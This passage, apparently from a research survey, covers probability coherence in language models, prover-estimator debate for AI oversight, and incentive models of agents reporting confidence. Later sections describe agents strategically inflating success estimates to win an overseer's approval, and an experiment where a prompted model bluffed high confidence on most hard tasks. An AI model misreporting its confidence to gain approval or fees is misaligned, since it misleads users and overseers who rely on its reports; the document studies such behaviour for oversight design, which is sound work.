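Relevant information didn't always help either. Listing how many of the past 60 returns fell in each range made the model more coherent, but telling it to count them itself and then apply its judgment made it much less coherent, as did adding a news headline about the company. The listed counts give all 14 forecasts the same starting point, whereas a separate judgment in each session can move them in different directions.

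Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so averaging its answers helped only slightly, and far less than it helped Yuan and colleagues' web-searching forecaster.

### Asking separately and asking together

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared, falling to about the level that rounding would produce.

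Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar difference with other models in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They took questions about future events, such as whether a new Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and wrote related questions for each. They then checked whether the models' answers followed three rules: the probabilities of all the possibilities total 100%, a broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one, and two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. With a separate chat for each question, a bettor could exploit the answers in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were in one conversation, the share of exploitable scenarios fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 30 for Gemma 4. The test counts exploitable answers however small the profit, so it doesn't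 show how large the errors were.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one chat to the next. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, are more suspicious of joint questioning, because a model that sees all the possibilities can make its numbers add up by simple arithmetic. This hides the inconsistency without making any of the answers better informed.

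Their own results support this. They compared two ways of getting confidences from four small models on trivia questions. In the first, the model listed several possible answers in a single reply, with a confidence for each. In the second, it judged each possible answer separately, and the researchers divided its confidence in the main answer by the sum of its confidences in all the answers. The second method gave a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy for three of the four models. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 0.34 with the first method and 0.17 with the second.

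Opposing debaters are an extreme case of separate questioning, because each answers in its own conversation, with its own instructions, private reasoning and speeches. If a remark about a phone battery can shift a forecast, being told to defend one side probably can too, and the two debaters receive opposite instructions. An overseer should therefore expect their stated chances of winning to add up to more than 100%, even if neither model has anything to gain by exaggerating. To estimate the excess, the overseer could show the transcript to two fresh copies of the model with no assigned side, and ask one for the probability that the first debater wins and the other for the probability that the second does.

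Andrews advises testers to keep the model in one role for each set of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. This is a good reason to run the linear program on each debater's answers separately before running it on their combined answers. Honest debaters can do badly on the combined test, as Alice and Bob do in the example with two private clues.

Asking the debaters together would remove the excess but also most of the information in it, because the second to answer could see the first number and subtract it from 100%. Using another model to reconcile the answers may not work well either. Kotawala (2026) tried three remedies in systems that combine several model calls: retrieving more information, describing in the prompt how the possibilities divide up, and having a model combine the answers. Each failed or made matters worse.

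### Dividing by the total

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, DINCO, corrects individual confidences using their total. They start from the idea that models are suggestible, meaning that seeing a claim makes a model more confident in it, especially if the model knows little about the subject. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give a 60% chance that he was born in 1980 and, in another chat, a 60% chance that he was born in 1990.

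They assume that suggestibility multiplies the model's underlying confidence in each rival claim by roughly the same number. The underlying confidences should total 100%, so the stated total reveals the multiplier, and dividing by it undoes the inflation:

corrected confidence = stated confidence / max(1, total of stated confidences).

Two debaters who are each 83% confident have a total of 166%, so each one's confidence becomes 50%. The "max" leaves totals below 100% unchanged, since the correct answer may be missing from the list.

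If this explanation is right, totals should be higher on questions the model gets wrong, because those are mostly the ones it has learned least about. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions and found that both the mean and the median total were higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Many wrong answers had totals near zero, as one would expect if the model could detect gaps in its knowledge, but others had very high totals. The higher averages fit the explanation, though they don't rule out other reasons why a model might accept many answers to a hard question.

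For open questions, the model has to suggest plausible wrong answers itself. A separate small language model checks whether these contradict the main answer and whether any repeat each other. Without those checks, dividing by the total increased Qwen3-8B's calibration error on trivia from 0.24 to 0.36, because the total counted the same answer several times.

The full method averages the corrected confidence with the share of fresh attempts that give the same answer. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy on trivia questions for the first four models and on harder factual questions for the last two.

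| Model | Stated confidence | Divided by the total | Full DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

Division alone reduced the gap for every model. With Qwen3-8B, the full method used ten model calls per question and still outperformed 100 repeated attempts without division. But the full method relied on the models' internal word probabilities. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only the text of replies from GPT-4.1 and Gemini, division still reduced the gap, but the corrected confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

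Whether an overseer should divide two debaters' confidences by their total depends on why that total exceeds 100%. If both debaters inflated their confidence by the same factor, dividing recovers the original numbers. Dividing also happens to work when Alice and Bob have conflicting clues and each is 80% confident, because it gives them 50% each, as sharing their clues would. But when both clues favour Alice, her 80% and Bob's 20% already total 100%, so dividing doesn't change them, although sharing the clues would raise her confidence to 94%.

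Division works badly if only one debater is overconfident. Suppose Alice states 80% and Bob states 60%, and Alice really does win 80% of such debates. Division gives her 57% and Bob 43%, which lowers his inflated number but makes her accurate one much worse. It also rewards exaggeration. A debater who honestly says 50% against an opponent who says 100% gets 33%. The nearest coherent forecast under the linear program has the same weakness. It subtracts half the excess from each debater's number, leaving the honest debater with 25%.

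### Passing without being informative

Andrews and Sarkar's extreme example of a coherent but useless forecaster is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. It gives every event a probability of 0% or 100%, and no set of bets can exploit it without risking a loss.

A model can also pass some checks by stating high confidence in everything. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) developed a set of tests, CoherenceBench, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They had a Qwen reasoning model answer each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and state its confidence in each answer. The confidences in different answers to the same question should total 100%, but the totals were off by an average of about 506 percentage points.

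The same stated confidences did well on a test with two-step questions. Someone who can work out when a film's director was born should be at least as confident of the date after learning who the director was. The model's stated confidences broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, mainly because nearly all of them were close to 100%, which left little room for them to differ. Matta and colleagues then measured confidence by how many of the 16 attempts gave the same answer. These shares necessarily add up to 100%, but they broke the two-step rule 31% of the time. They acknowledge that either the model's beliefs could be incoherent or repeated attempts could be a poor measure of them.

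A model can also look coherent by rarely taking a side. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) asked four small models whether a claim followed from some premises and, separately, whether its negation did. Consistent premises can't imply both, so the two probabilities shouldn't total more than 100%. Qwen2.5-3B had the smallest average excess over 100%, 2.5 points, but it was confident enough to choose an answer in only 7.4% of the 204 examples, and its two probabilities totalled 11.5% on average. TinyLlama chose an answer in 79.4% of examples, but its total exceeded 100% every time and averaged about 170%. Ranking the models by excess alone would put Qwen2.5-3B first, although it classified 38% of the examples correctly and two of the other models classified more correctly.

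Low totals were acceptable in that experiment because sometimes neither the claim nor its negation followed. In a debate with exactly one winner, low totals are as incoherent as high ones. Two debaters whose confidences totalled 11.5% would have no excess, but the linear program would give them a score of 0.44.

Training a model to be coherent can produce these empty answers. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta and colleagues report that penalising a model for answers a bettor could exploit improved its coherence more than training it with Brier scores. But in the first training experiment in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, two of four runs with such a penalty made the model more coherent while reducing it to guessing on simple chains of reasoning. Some of its answers had collapsed to 50%, and others had become extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. Adding a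 Brier penalty on claims with known answers prevented this in eight of ten later runs. An overseer who rewards debaters for coherence would likewise need to include some questions with known answers.

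## A debate protocol that pays for finding inconsistent probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. The protocol penalises inconsistent probabilities and checks the last of them against a human judgement. One debater, the prover, answers a question and breaks the argument for its answer into ever smaller parts. The other, the estimator, only states how likely the parts are to be true. The prover earns a reward by predicting where the estimator's probabilities will conflict.

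### Flaws that neither debater can find

The protocol is a response to obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that some step is wrong but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number. Fast tests prove that it isn't prime, so it has factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factors, then split this into the claims that it has none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But a reliable way to pick the false one would also be a way to factor the number, so the honest debater can only guess.

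The same trick works in pure logic. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks an unrelated statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but only someone who knows whether A is true can tell which. Splitting each statement in a similar way doubles the number of statements and still leaves just one false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, and an honest debater who can challenge only one has about a 0.1% chance of choosing correctly.

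Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in debates between people about physics questions. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every question they studied. A judge can't reject every long argument that a single bad step would ruin, because honest arguments often have this form too.

### One round of the protocol

The prover begins by answering yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A computer then draws yes or no with that probability, and the prover gets a small reward if the draw matches its answer. The first round tests the estimator's opening probability, and each later round tests its probability for a smaller claim:

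1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into parts. A fixed rule combines them, for example that the claim is true if most of its parts are.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the parts, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
4. The computer draws one combination from that distribution and applies the rule to it. This settles the prover's reward, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
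5. The prover chooses one part, which becomes the claim for the next round.

If p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, the prover's reward in step 4 is

w × s × (outcome − p).

Here w is the round's weight. The sign s is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high", and 0 if it said "about right". The outcome is 1 if the drawn combination makes the claim true and 0 otherwise.

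Suppose the estimator gave a claim 30%, the prover says this is too low, and the estimator's distribution over the parts then implies 60%. In 60% of draws the outcome is 1 and the prover gains 0.7w. In the other 40% the outcome is 0 and it loses 0.3w. Its average gain is 0.42w − 0.12w = 0.3w, the size of the inconsistency times the weight. If the prover had said "too high", it would have lost 0.3w on average. It has to choose a direction before it sees the new distribution, so it must predict the inconsistency.

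The estimator needs a joint distribution because separate probabilities can leave out how the claims depend on each other. In the factoring example, it might assign each half of the claim a 50% chance of being true but zero probability to both being true. Two separate figures of 50% can't express that. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this in their own debates by having debaters give the second claim's probability assuming the first was true.

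In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the verdict replaces the computer's draw. A copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for this claim, so the prover can't tailor the evidence to the path the debate took.

### Why honest uncertainty protects the estimator

The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Suppose the prover thinks the final claim has a probability π of being true, and the estimator has said p. By choosing the better direction, the prover expects to gain

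w × |π − p|.

This is zero when p = π. The estimator therefore needs only a probability that the prover can't improve on.

Suppose an argument has ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which. An honest estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true and gives a 0% chance that all ten are true. If the prover picks a part and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1w the nine times out of ten that the part is true and loses 0.9w the one time it is false, so it breaks even on average.

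An overconfident estimator would lose. If it gave each part 99%, the prover could pick any part, say "too high" and gain 0.09w on average. These estimates would also contradict the estimator's own information that the whole claim is false, because if each of ten parts has a 99% chance of being true, there is at least a 90% chance that all ten are true.

### Consistency between levels instead of between opponents

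When an overseer adds up two debaters' confidences, each number comes from a debater defending a side. In prover-estimator debate, only the estimator states probabilities, so there is no total to check. The payments instead depend on how the estimator's probability for a claim compares with the probability implied by its distribution over the claim's parts. Paleka and colleagues ran similar checks on single forecasters.

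The estimator may have good reason to revise its probability between the two, since an argument laid out in parts can be informative. The rules allow this because the prover can't gain from changes that average zero. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters would have done badly under such rules because their confidence rose predictably during the debate.

The human verdict exposes an estimator that stays consistent by assigning 50% to every claim. The verdict is either 1 or 0, so a prover who knew the answer would gain half of the final round's weight, and that round has the largest weight in the debate.

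An overseer can use the payoffs to discourage misreporting but not to identify it, because they are the same whether the estimator is lying or sincerely mistaken.

They also depend on the judge. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the protocol by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Charlie Steiner asks about judges with a systematic bias, such as always rating negative-sounding claims as improbable. The prover could phrase the parts so that the estimator has to contradict either the judge or itself. Irving replies that systematic human error is a big issue for methods of this kind and needs separate work.

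### Arguments that survive small errors

A dishonest estimator can try to hide a large error about a claim in small errors about its parts. How well this works depends on the argument's stability. Suppose the estimator gives each part a probability of at most ε, a small number, of having the wrong answer. The argument is ρ-stable if the combined answer then has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

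*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support it. At least 17 of those 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. An estimator that rejects the claim outright must therefore be off by about 25 points on at least one paper, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error overturns it. The estimator can then assume that exactly one of the 50 is wrong, give each a 2% chance of being the wrong one, and reject the whole claim with errors of only 2 points. Here ρ is 50. A proof with 50 steps that must all be correct is just as fragile.

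The protocol makes up for these shrinking errors by multiplying the weight by ρ each round. Suppose ρ is 4 and there are two rounds of splitting before the human judgement, so the weights are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The estimator gives 60% to a claim that is certainly true, an error of 40 points. If its distribution over the parts is accurate, it loses 0.4 × 1/16 = 0.025 in the first round. It can avoid this loss only with a distribution that also implies 60%, which requires an error of at least 10 points on some part. An honest prover picks that part, and the estimator loses 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025 in the second round. If it spreads the error out again, it is still 2.5 points off at the human judgement and loses 0.025 there, so delaying the loss doesn't reduce it. The estimator did save 0.4 × 1/64, or about 0.006, on the opening draw, where the weight is only 1/64.

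One way to make an argument stable is to support each judgement with many pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. If all 99 papers support a claim, 50 would have to be wrong to overturn it, and ρ is only about 2. But the vote is unreliable if the papers' errors are correlated, for example because they all use the same faulty dataset. The protocol doesn't check for this, so the overseer has to establish separately that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as one of the protocol's main limitations.

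Whether most true claims have stable arguments is an open question. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, says the protocol doesn't solve the examples that first revealed the problem. Solving those requires a way to tell honest but fragile arguments from dishonest ones, and the protocol treats both as untrustworthy. She thinks it possible that debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know, but also that there are exceptions.

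### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems about yes-or-no questions whose correct answers have a complete supporting argument. A person could check this argument step by step if it were shorter. It splits into parts over d levels, with q parts at each split.

The first theorem, completeness, concerns honest provers. If the prover can correctly answer the question and every part, and the argument is ρ-stable, its average reward is at least

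1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever the estimator does. In the example with a ρ of 4 and two levels, that is 1/64. With five levels it would be 1/4,096, so the reward for honesty shrinks quickly as arguments get deeper.

The second theorem, soundness, limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below

(share of questions it answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

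where η is a margin that can be as small as the designer likes, at a price. A prover that is right 60% of the time earns at most 60% of the honest reward, plus the margin. This holds even if the argument is fragile and neither debater can solve the parts. An honest prover with a fragile argument may lose, which makes the protocol less useful, but a dishonest one doesn't gain by obfuscating.

Together, the theorems imply that a prover trained to equilibrium will usually answer correctly. If the assumptions rarely fail and η is set to 1% of the honest reward, the prover gets fewer than about 5% of questions wrong.

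The price of a small η is a larger estimator. In the proof, its size grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question and each call to the prover counts as one step. Each additional part multiplies the exponential factor by eight. It is 32,768 for five parts and about a billion for ten. For the 99 papers, it would have 90 digits. This is an upper limit from one method of proof, and a real estimator might manage with much less, but it limits the guarantee to arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

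Another limitation is that the proof shows a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to build one. It starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever the prover could tell the estimator's answers from the true ones, a correction removes that advantage. The number of corrections needed is limited, but each one requires the true answers. Nobody can therefore carry out the procedure on the questions that matter, and training has to find a good estimator some other way.

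The estimator in the proof responds to a prover whose strategy is already fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times during training for each update to the prover. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure that the debate gives the right answer to any particular one.

Finally, the debaters must know roughly the same things. In the argument with ten parts, a prover that knew which part was false could always pick a different one, claim that 90% was too low for it, and gain 0.1w every time. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Irving explains that the theory assumes debaters with similar knowledge and computing power, such as two copies of a model. A much stronger prover could hide flaws that the estimator had no defence against.

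### What the correction changed

In the 2025 version, the estimator took the parts in order and estimated each one's probability conditional on the answers already drawn for the earlier parts. An argument counted as stable only if the error in the combined answer was smaller than the largest error in any part. The corrected version has the estimator state the joint distribution, and measures its error on each part by that part's overall probability. It also allows the combined error to be up to ρ times as large as the errors in the parts.

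Correlated errors can make a combined answer less accurate, even when the error in each part stays the same. When a majority of three true parts decides the answer, and each part has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if an estimator gives a 10% chance to all three parts being false at once, each part is still 10 points off, and the combined answer is also 10 points off. The combined error is larger if the estimator instead makes exactly two parts false at a time, with a 5% chance for each of the three pairs. Each part is again 10 points off, but the combined answer is 15 points off, so ρ is 1.5. When errors can be correlated, ρ is at least 1 for any argument that depends on its parts.

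The corrected guarantee requires a larger estimator. The exponential factor in the estimator's size was 2^(2q) in the original theorem, and the correction adds another factor of 2^q, which comes from writing out a probability for every combination of answers.

It also partly answers another of Barnes's objections, that the 2025 version's definition of stability ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step. The corrected theorem covers such proofs, but the honest reward becomes prohibitively small. If every split has 50 parts that must all be true, ρ is 50 and the honest reward is 1/50^(d+1). The prover then does little better than in a debate where the opponent picks parts to challenge at random.

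### The same guarantee without probabilities

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, have since found a simpler protocol that works for the same stable arguments and needs no stated probabilities. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which of them are true. She loses if Bob can show that the argument is too fragile, meaning that its ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, using chances he calculates from the argument's structure. The debate continues with that part, and so on until a person judges the last one.

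Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim, but the claim is false. At least 17 of the 66 must then be wrong, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a wrong one. In general, his chance is at least 1/ρ at each level, so a debate with d levels exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, which is one in 64 when ρ is 4 and d is 3. Repeating that debate 300 times gives a more than 99% chance of exposing a false answer. This takes 300 human judgements, whereas an argument with 99 parts at each of three levels has about 970,000 final claims to check.

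This protocol's guarantees are stronger because they hold for every question, not just on average, and each debater's honest strategy works whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only question the human judge and can't use any knowledge of how the judge decides. The number of judgements such a protocol needs to check an argument of this kind grows in proportion to ρ^d.

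These results suggest that the guarantees of prover-estimator debate come mainly from stability rather than from the stated probabilities. In both protocols, the second debater does not have to find the flaw, because it can admit uncertainty in one and choose at random in the other. Probabilities could still help in training, because they let the debaters earn rewards in every round instead of only at the end.

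### A first experiment

Guan and Hou (2026) describe their experiment in *When Debate Fails* as the first to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used questions about passages several thousand words long, and the prover had to argue that a particular multiple-choice answer was correct. Both debaters were copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and further runs used versions with 3 and 8 billion. Two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

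Neither debater learned much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's parts had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

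Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and how language models learn, and argue that the models' small size alone doesn't explain it. Their evidence doesn't settle this, because a prover that can't write a sensible argument can't respond to incentives, good or bad, and all the models they trained were small and are now far behind the best ones. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds of training.

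The experiment also left out the protocol's distinctive penalty for inconsistency between levels. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator with Brier scores against the stronger models' answers. This requires an answer for every part, which an overseer lacks on hard questions. They didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws either, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. They propose training an estimator on its own until it is calibrated, then adding a prover, and only then testing the pair on hidden flaws.

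## When an AI agent is rewarded for sounding confident

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the agent's best strategy only if the score is its whole reward. Often the report also influences a decision the agent has a stake in. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. She will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the chance is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she books it. When the real chance of rain is just below the threshold, the forecaster can get the kickback by exaggerating slightly, with almost no loss of accuracy.

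The mayor can restore honesty by subtracting the value of the kickback from the forecaster's pay whenever she books the hall, so that the forecaster gains only by being accurate. To do this, she has to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster. If she knows only roughly, the forecaster may still misreport somewhat, but she can limit this by making the accuracy payment more sensitive to errors near her threshold. She could also ignore forecasters who have a stake in her decision, but Boutilier points out that decision makers often need their forecasts. For example, a company may need a division head to forecast demand for a product that would increase that person's influence.

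### One report, two payments

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) applies Boutilier's idea to an AI agent that asks for permission to act. The overseer can't charge the agent for permission, because the agent has no money and its training has already fixed how it values accuracy. The overseer can only decide which reports to approve.

Let p be the agent's real estimate that its action will succeed and r the estimate it reports. Under the Brier score, misreporting costs the agent (r − p)² on average, so it chooses r to maximise

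γq(r) − β(r − p)².

Here q(r) is the chance that the overseer approves a report of r, γ is the value the agent puts on approval, and β is the weight it puts on accuracy. Only the ratio γ/β matters, which is the value of approval measured in units of accuracy.

Suppose the overseer gains from approving actions with more than a 60% chance of success and loses from approving the rest, and the agent's prize for approval is worth 0.04. If the overseer therefore approves every report of 60% or more, an agent that believes 45% can claim 60%, taking a penalty of 0.15² = 0.0225 to win the 0.04 prize. Every agent that believes between 40% and 60% would do the same, so the overseer would approve many actions it should refuse.

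The remedy is a higher bar. The overseer raises it until an agent at exactly 60% gains nothing by pretending:

(bar − 0.6)² = 0.04, so the bar is 80%.

| Agent's real estimate | Cost of reporting 80% | Best report | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 50% | No |
| 59% | 0.0441 | 59% | No |
| 65% | 0.0225 | 80% | Yes |
| 75% | 0.0025 | 80% | Yes |
| 90% | 0.01 | 90% | Yes |

The agent that believes 65% exaggerates by 15 points, but exaggerating isn't worthwhile for the one that believes 50%. So the overseer approves the same actions as it would if it could read the agents' real estimates.

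The 80% bar works for any mix of good and bad requests, but whether it works depends on the size of the prize. If approval were worth 0.09, agents above 50% would claim at least 80%, and the overseer would again approve some bad actions. If the prize were worth more than 0.4² = 0.16, no bar would be high enough, since some agents below 60% would gain even by claiming 100%. The overseer could instead approve only some of the reports of 100%. With a prize of 0.32, approving half of them reduces the expected prize to 0.16, which deters the agents below 60%.

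Some misreporting is unavoidable if the overseer wants to sort the requests correctly. If the chance of approval equalled the report, so that a report of 70% had a 70% chance of approval, nearly every agent would exaggerate by the same 2 points, and the overseer could subtract them. But this rule would approve many bad actions and refuse many good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best approval rule is never a straight line of this kind, as long as the prize is small enough for a bar to exist. Every rule that sorts perfectly makes all the agents between 60% and 80% report 80%, and nobody can work back from that number to what each one believed. In this example, the agents would send the same reports even if the cutoff were gradual, with the chance of approval rising steadily from zero at 70% to certainty at 80%.

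An overseer who only approves or refuses loses nothing from the exaggeration, because the higher approval threshold already allows for it. But anyone who uses the number itself is worse off, such as a clinician who reads an inflated triage score or an overseer who adds up two debaters' confidences.

### Coherent estimates, incoherent reports

Lovén and Tarkoma analyse one agent making one decision, so applying their result to two debaters is only an illustration. Suppose two debaters defend opposite answers, exactly one of which is right. Each reports the probability that its own answer is right, receives a Brier score for that report, and wins a prize worth 0.04 if the report reaches 80%. One believes its answer has a 65% chance of being right and the other believes its answer has a 35% chance, so their real estimates add up to 100% and are coherent.

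The first debater reports 80%. To report 80% as well, the second would have to exaggerate by 45 points and take a penalty of about 0.20, so it reports its true 35%. The total is 115%, and the 15-point excess comes entirely from the first debater, which knows its real chances but strategically overstates them.

With the same bar and prize, real estimates of 61% and 39% would produce a total of 119%, and 75% and 25% would produce 105%. Debaters at 55% and 45% would both report their real estimates, as would debaters at 90% and 10%. The total also depends on where the overseer sets the bar. At 60%, the debaters at 55% and 45% would both report 60%, for a total of 120%.

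The overseer sees only the reports, which would be the same if the first debater sincerely but wrongly believed 80%.

A large collection of reports might help show whether agents are reporting strategically. If agents' real estimates vary smoothly, honest reports should too, whereas strategic agents would produce a cluster at exactly 80% and a gap from 60% to 80%. But language models use some numbers more often than others anyway. The two models in Vamosi's experiment rarely stated a confidence between 65% and 80%, even though they had no approval bar to clear.

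Checking stated confidences against known outcomes can also reveal the exaggeration. The number of outcomes needed scales with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so detecting a 5-point exaggeration takes about nine times as many outcomes as detecting a 15-point one.

Asking several agents the same question may not help, because if they all exaggerate by the same amount, they can look like honest agents reporting good news. Exaggeration is easier to detect in opposing debaters, because the sum of their stated confidences rises when both exaggerate.

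### An agent that lives on its reputation

Lovén and Tarkoma's agent makes one report and is penalised for inaccuracy. A commercial agent might instead earn a fee each time someone uses it, with only its reputation to restrain it. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse this situation as a two-round game and then put a language model in the agent's place.

In each round, a user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort she values at 0.50, or pay the agent a fee of 0.10 to try. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. She should therefore delegate only if the agent has more than a 60% chance of success.

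The agent privately learns whether the task is easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. It then reports one of those two numbers. An honest agent always reports the true one, while a strategic agent reports whichever earns it more. Agents also differ in ability, with 80% of tasks being easy for an able agent and 20% for a less able one. The user starts with one probability that the agent is honest and another that it is able, and updates both as she goes. If she does the task herself, she never finds out whether the agent would have succeeded.

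Strategic agents won't keep reporting honestly in this game. Suppose the user expects every agent to be truthful, so she delegates after a high report and refuses after a low one. An agent with a hard task can then report 85%, collect the fee and probably fail. Honest agents with easy tasks also fail 15% of the time, so she blames the failure on bad luck. Admitting that the task was hard would have lost the agent the fee and made it look less able, so it gains nothing from honesty in either round.

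Arghal and colleagues prove this for the two-round game, excluding final-round outcomes that leave both players worse off than necessary. In one such outcome, the user never delegates, whatever the report, even though delegating after a high report would benefit both players.

How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on what a failure would cost it. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If a failure would lose her trust, a bluff earns this round's fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. Let δ be the weight the agent gives to the first round and 1 − δ the weight it gives to the second. Bluffing every time then pays if

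δ > 0.85(1 − δ),

or when δ is above about 0.46. A more patient agent still bluffs on some hard tasks. If it never did, the user would go back to treating failures as bad luck, and bluffing would be free again.

### When claiming less confidence pays

An agent can also under-report its confidence by claiming that an easy task is hard. This usually hurts the agent, because the user refuses the task and the agent loses an easy fee. Under-reporting can benefit the agent only if the user treats a report of low confidence at least as favorably as one of high confidence.

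Honest agents make that difficult, because they report every easy task as easy. Strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if there are enough of them and they misreport enough. If h is the user's probability that the agent is honest, the condition is

share of hard tasks they call easy − share of easy tasks they call easy ≥ h/(1 − h).

When h is 20%, the difference must be at least 25 percentage points. When h is above 50%, it would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. Under-reporting therefore requires the user to believe that honest agents are a minority.

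In every equilibrium of this kind where the reports affect the agent's earnings, the strategic agent calls all its easy tasks hard and some of its hard tasks easy, so a low number is no more trustworthy than a high one. Similarly, if one debater overstated its confidence by 15 points and the other understated its own by 15, both reports would be wrong but their total would still be 100%.

### A model that knows its chances

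Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B, the open model from 2025 that Andrews and Sarkar also studied. In the prompt, they explained the game, told the model that it was a strategic and able agent, gave it its true chance of success (85% or 15%), and asked it to maximise its earnings. They combined 25 sets of user beliefs about honesty and ability with four values of δ, and ran each of the 100 resulting situations 20 times with an easy task and 20 times with a hard one. They calculated how an ideally rational user would respond instead of testing people.

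The model reported high confidence on 56.0% of the hard tasks and 98.3% of the easy ones. It bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 situations, and on 90% in the most extreme one.

If a model works on a problem and reports 85% confidence when its true chance is 15%, it may have misjudged the problem. Telling the model the true probability beforehand rules out that explanation. The model then has nothing to estimate, so a false number comes from the expected reward for sending it.

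By contrast, the copies in Prasad and Nguyen's debates that were told they had even odds opened with bets averaging 50%. They had little to gain from giving a false number, while GPT-OSS-120B could earn a fee. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that models can repeat a known probability accurately and may stop doing so when a different number is rewarded more.

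The model was told that it was strategic, that a strategic agent's report need not be true, and that it should maximise its payoff. The experiment therefore measures how the model pursues a goal it has been given. It doesn't test whether the model would exaggerate unprompted, or whether ordinary training would produce such a goal.

The rate also varied with the wording of the prompt. The 56.0% comes from a version in which the model first wrote down the payoffs it expected from each report. In four other versions, the rate was between 62% and 86%. A sixth version didn't explain what the user wanted, and the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must say the opposite of the truth, so the researchers discarded those results.

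The model bluffed less than the theory predicts for an agent whose reputation could survive a failure:

| Effect of a failure on trust | | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust survives | Model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| | Theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust is lost | Model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| | Theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

In both cases, the rate stayed roughly level until the first round mattered enough, and then jumped. The theory predicts that jump only when a failure would lose the user's trust, but the model seems to have behaved as if any failure could lose that trust.

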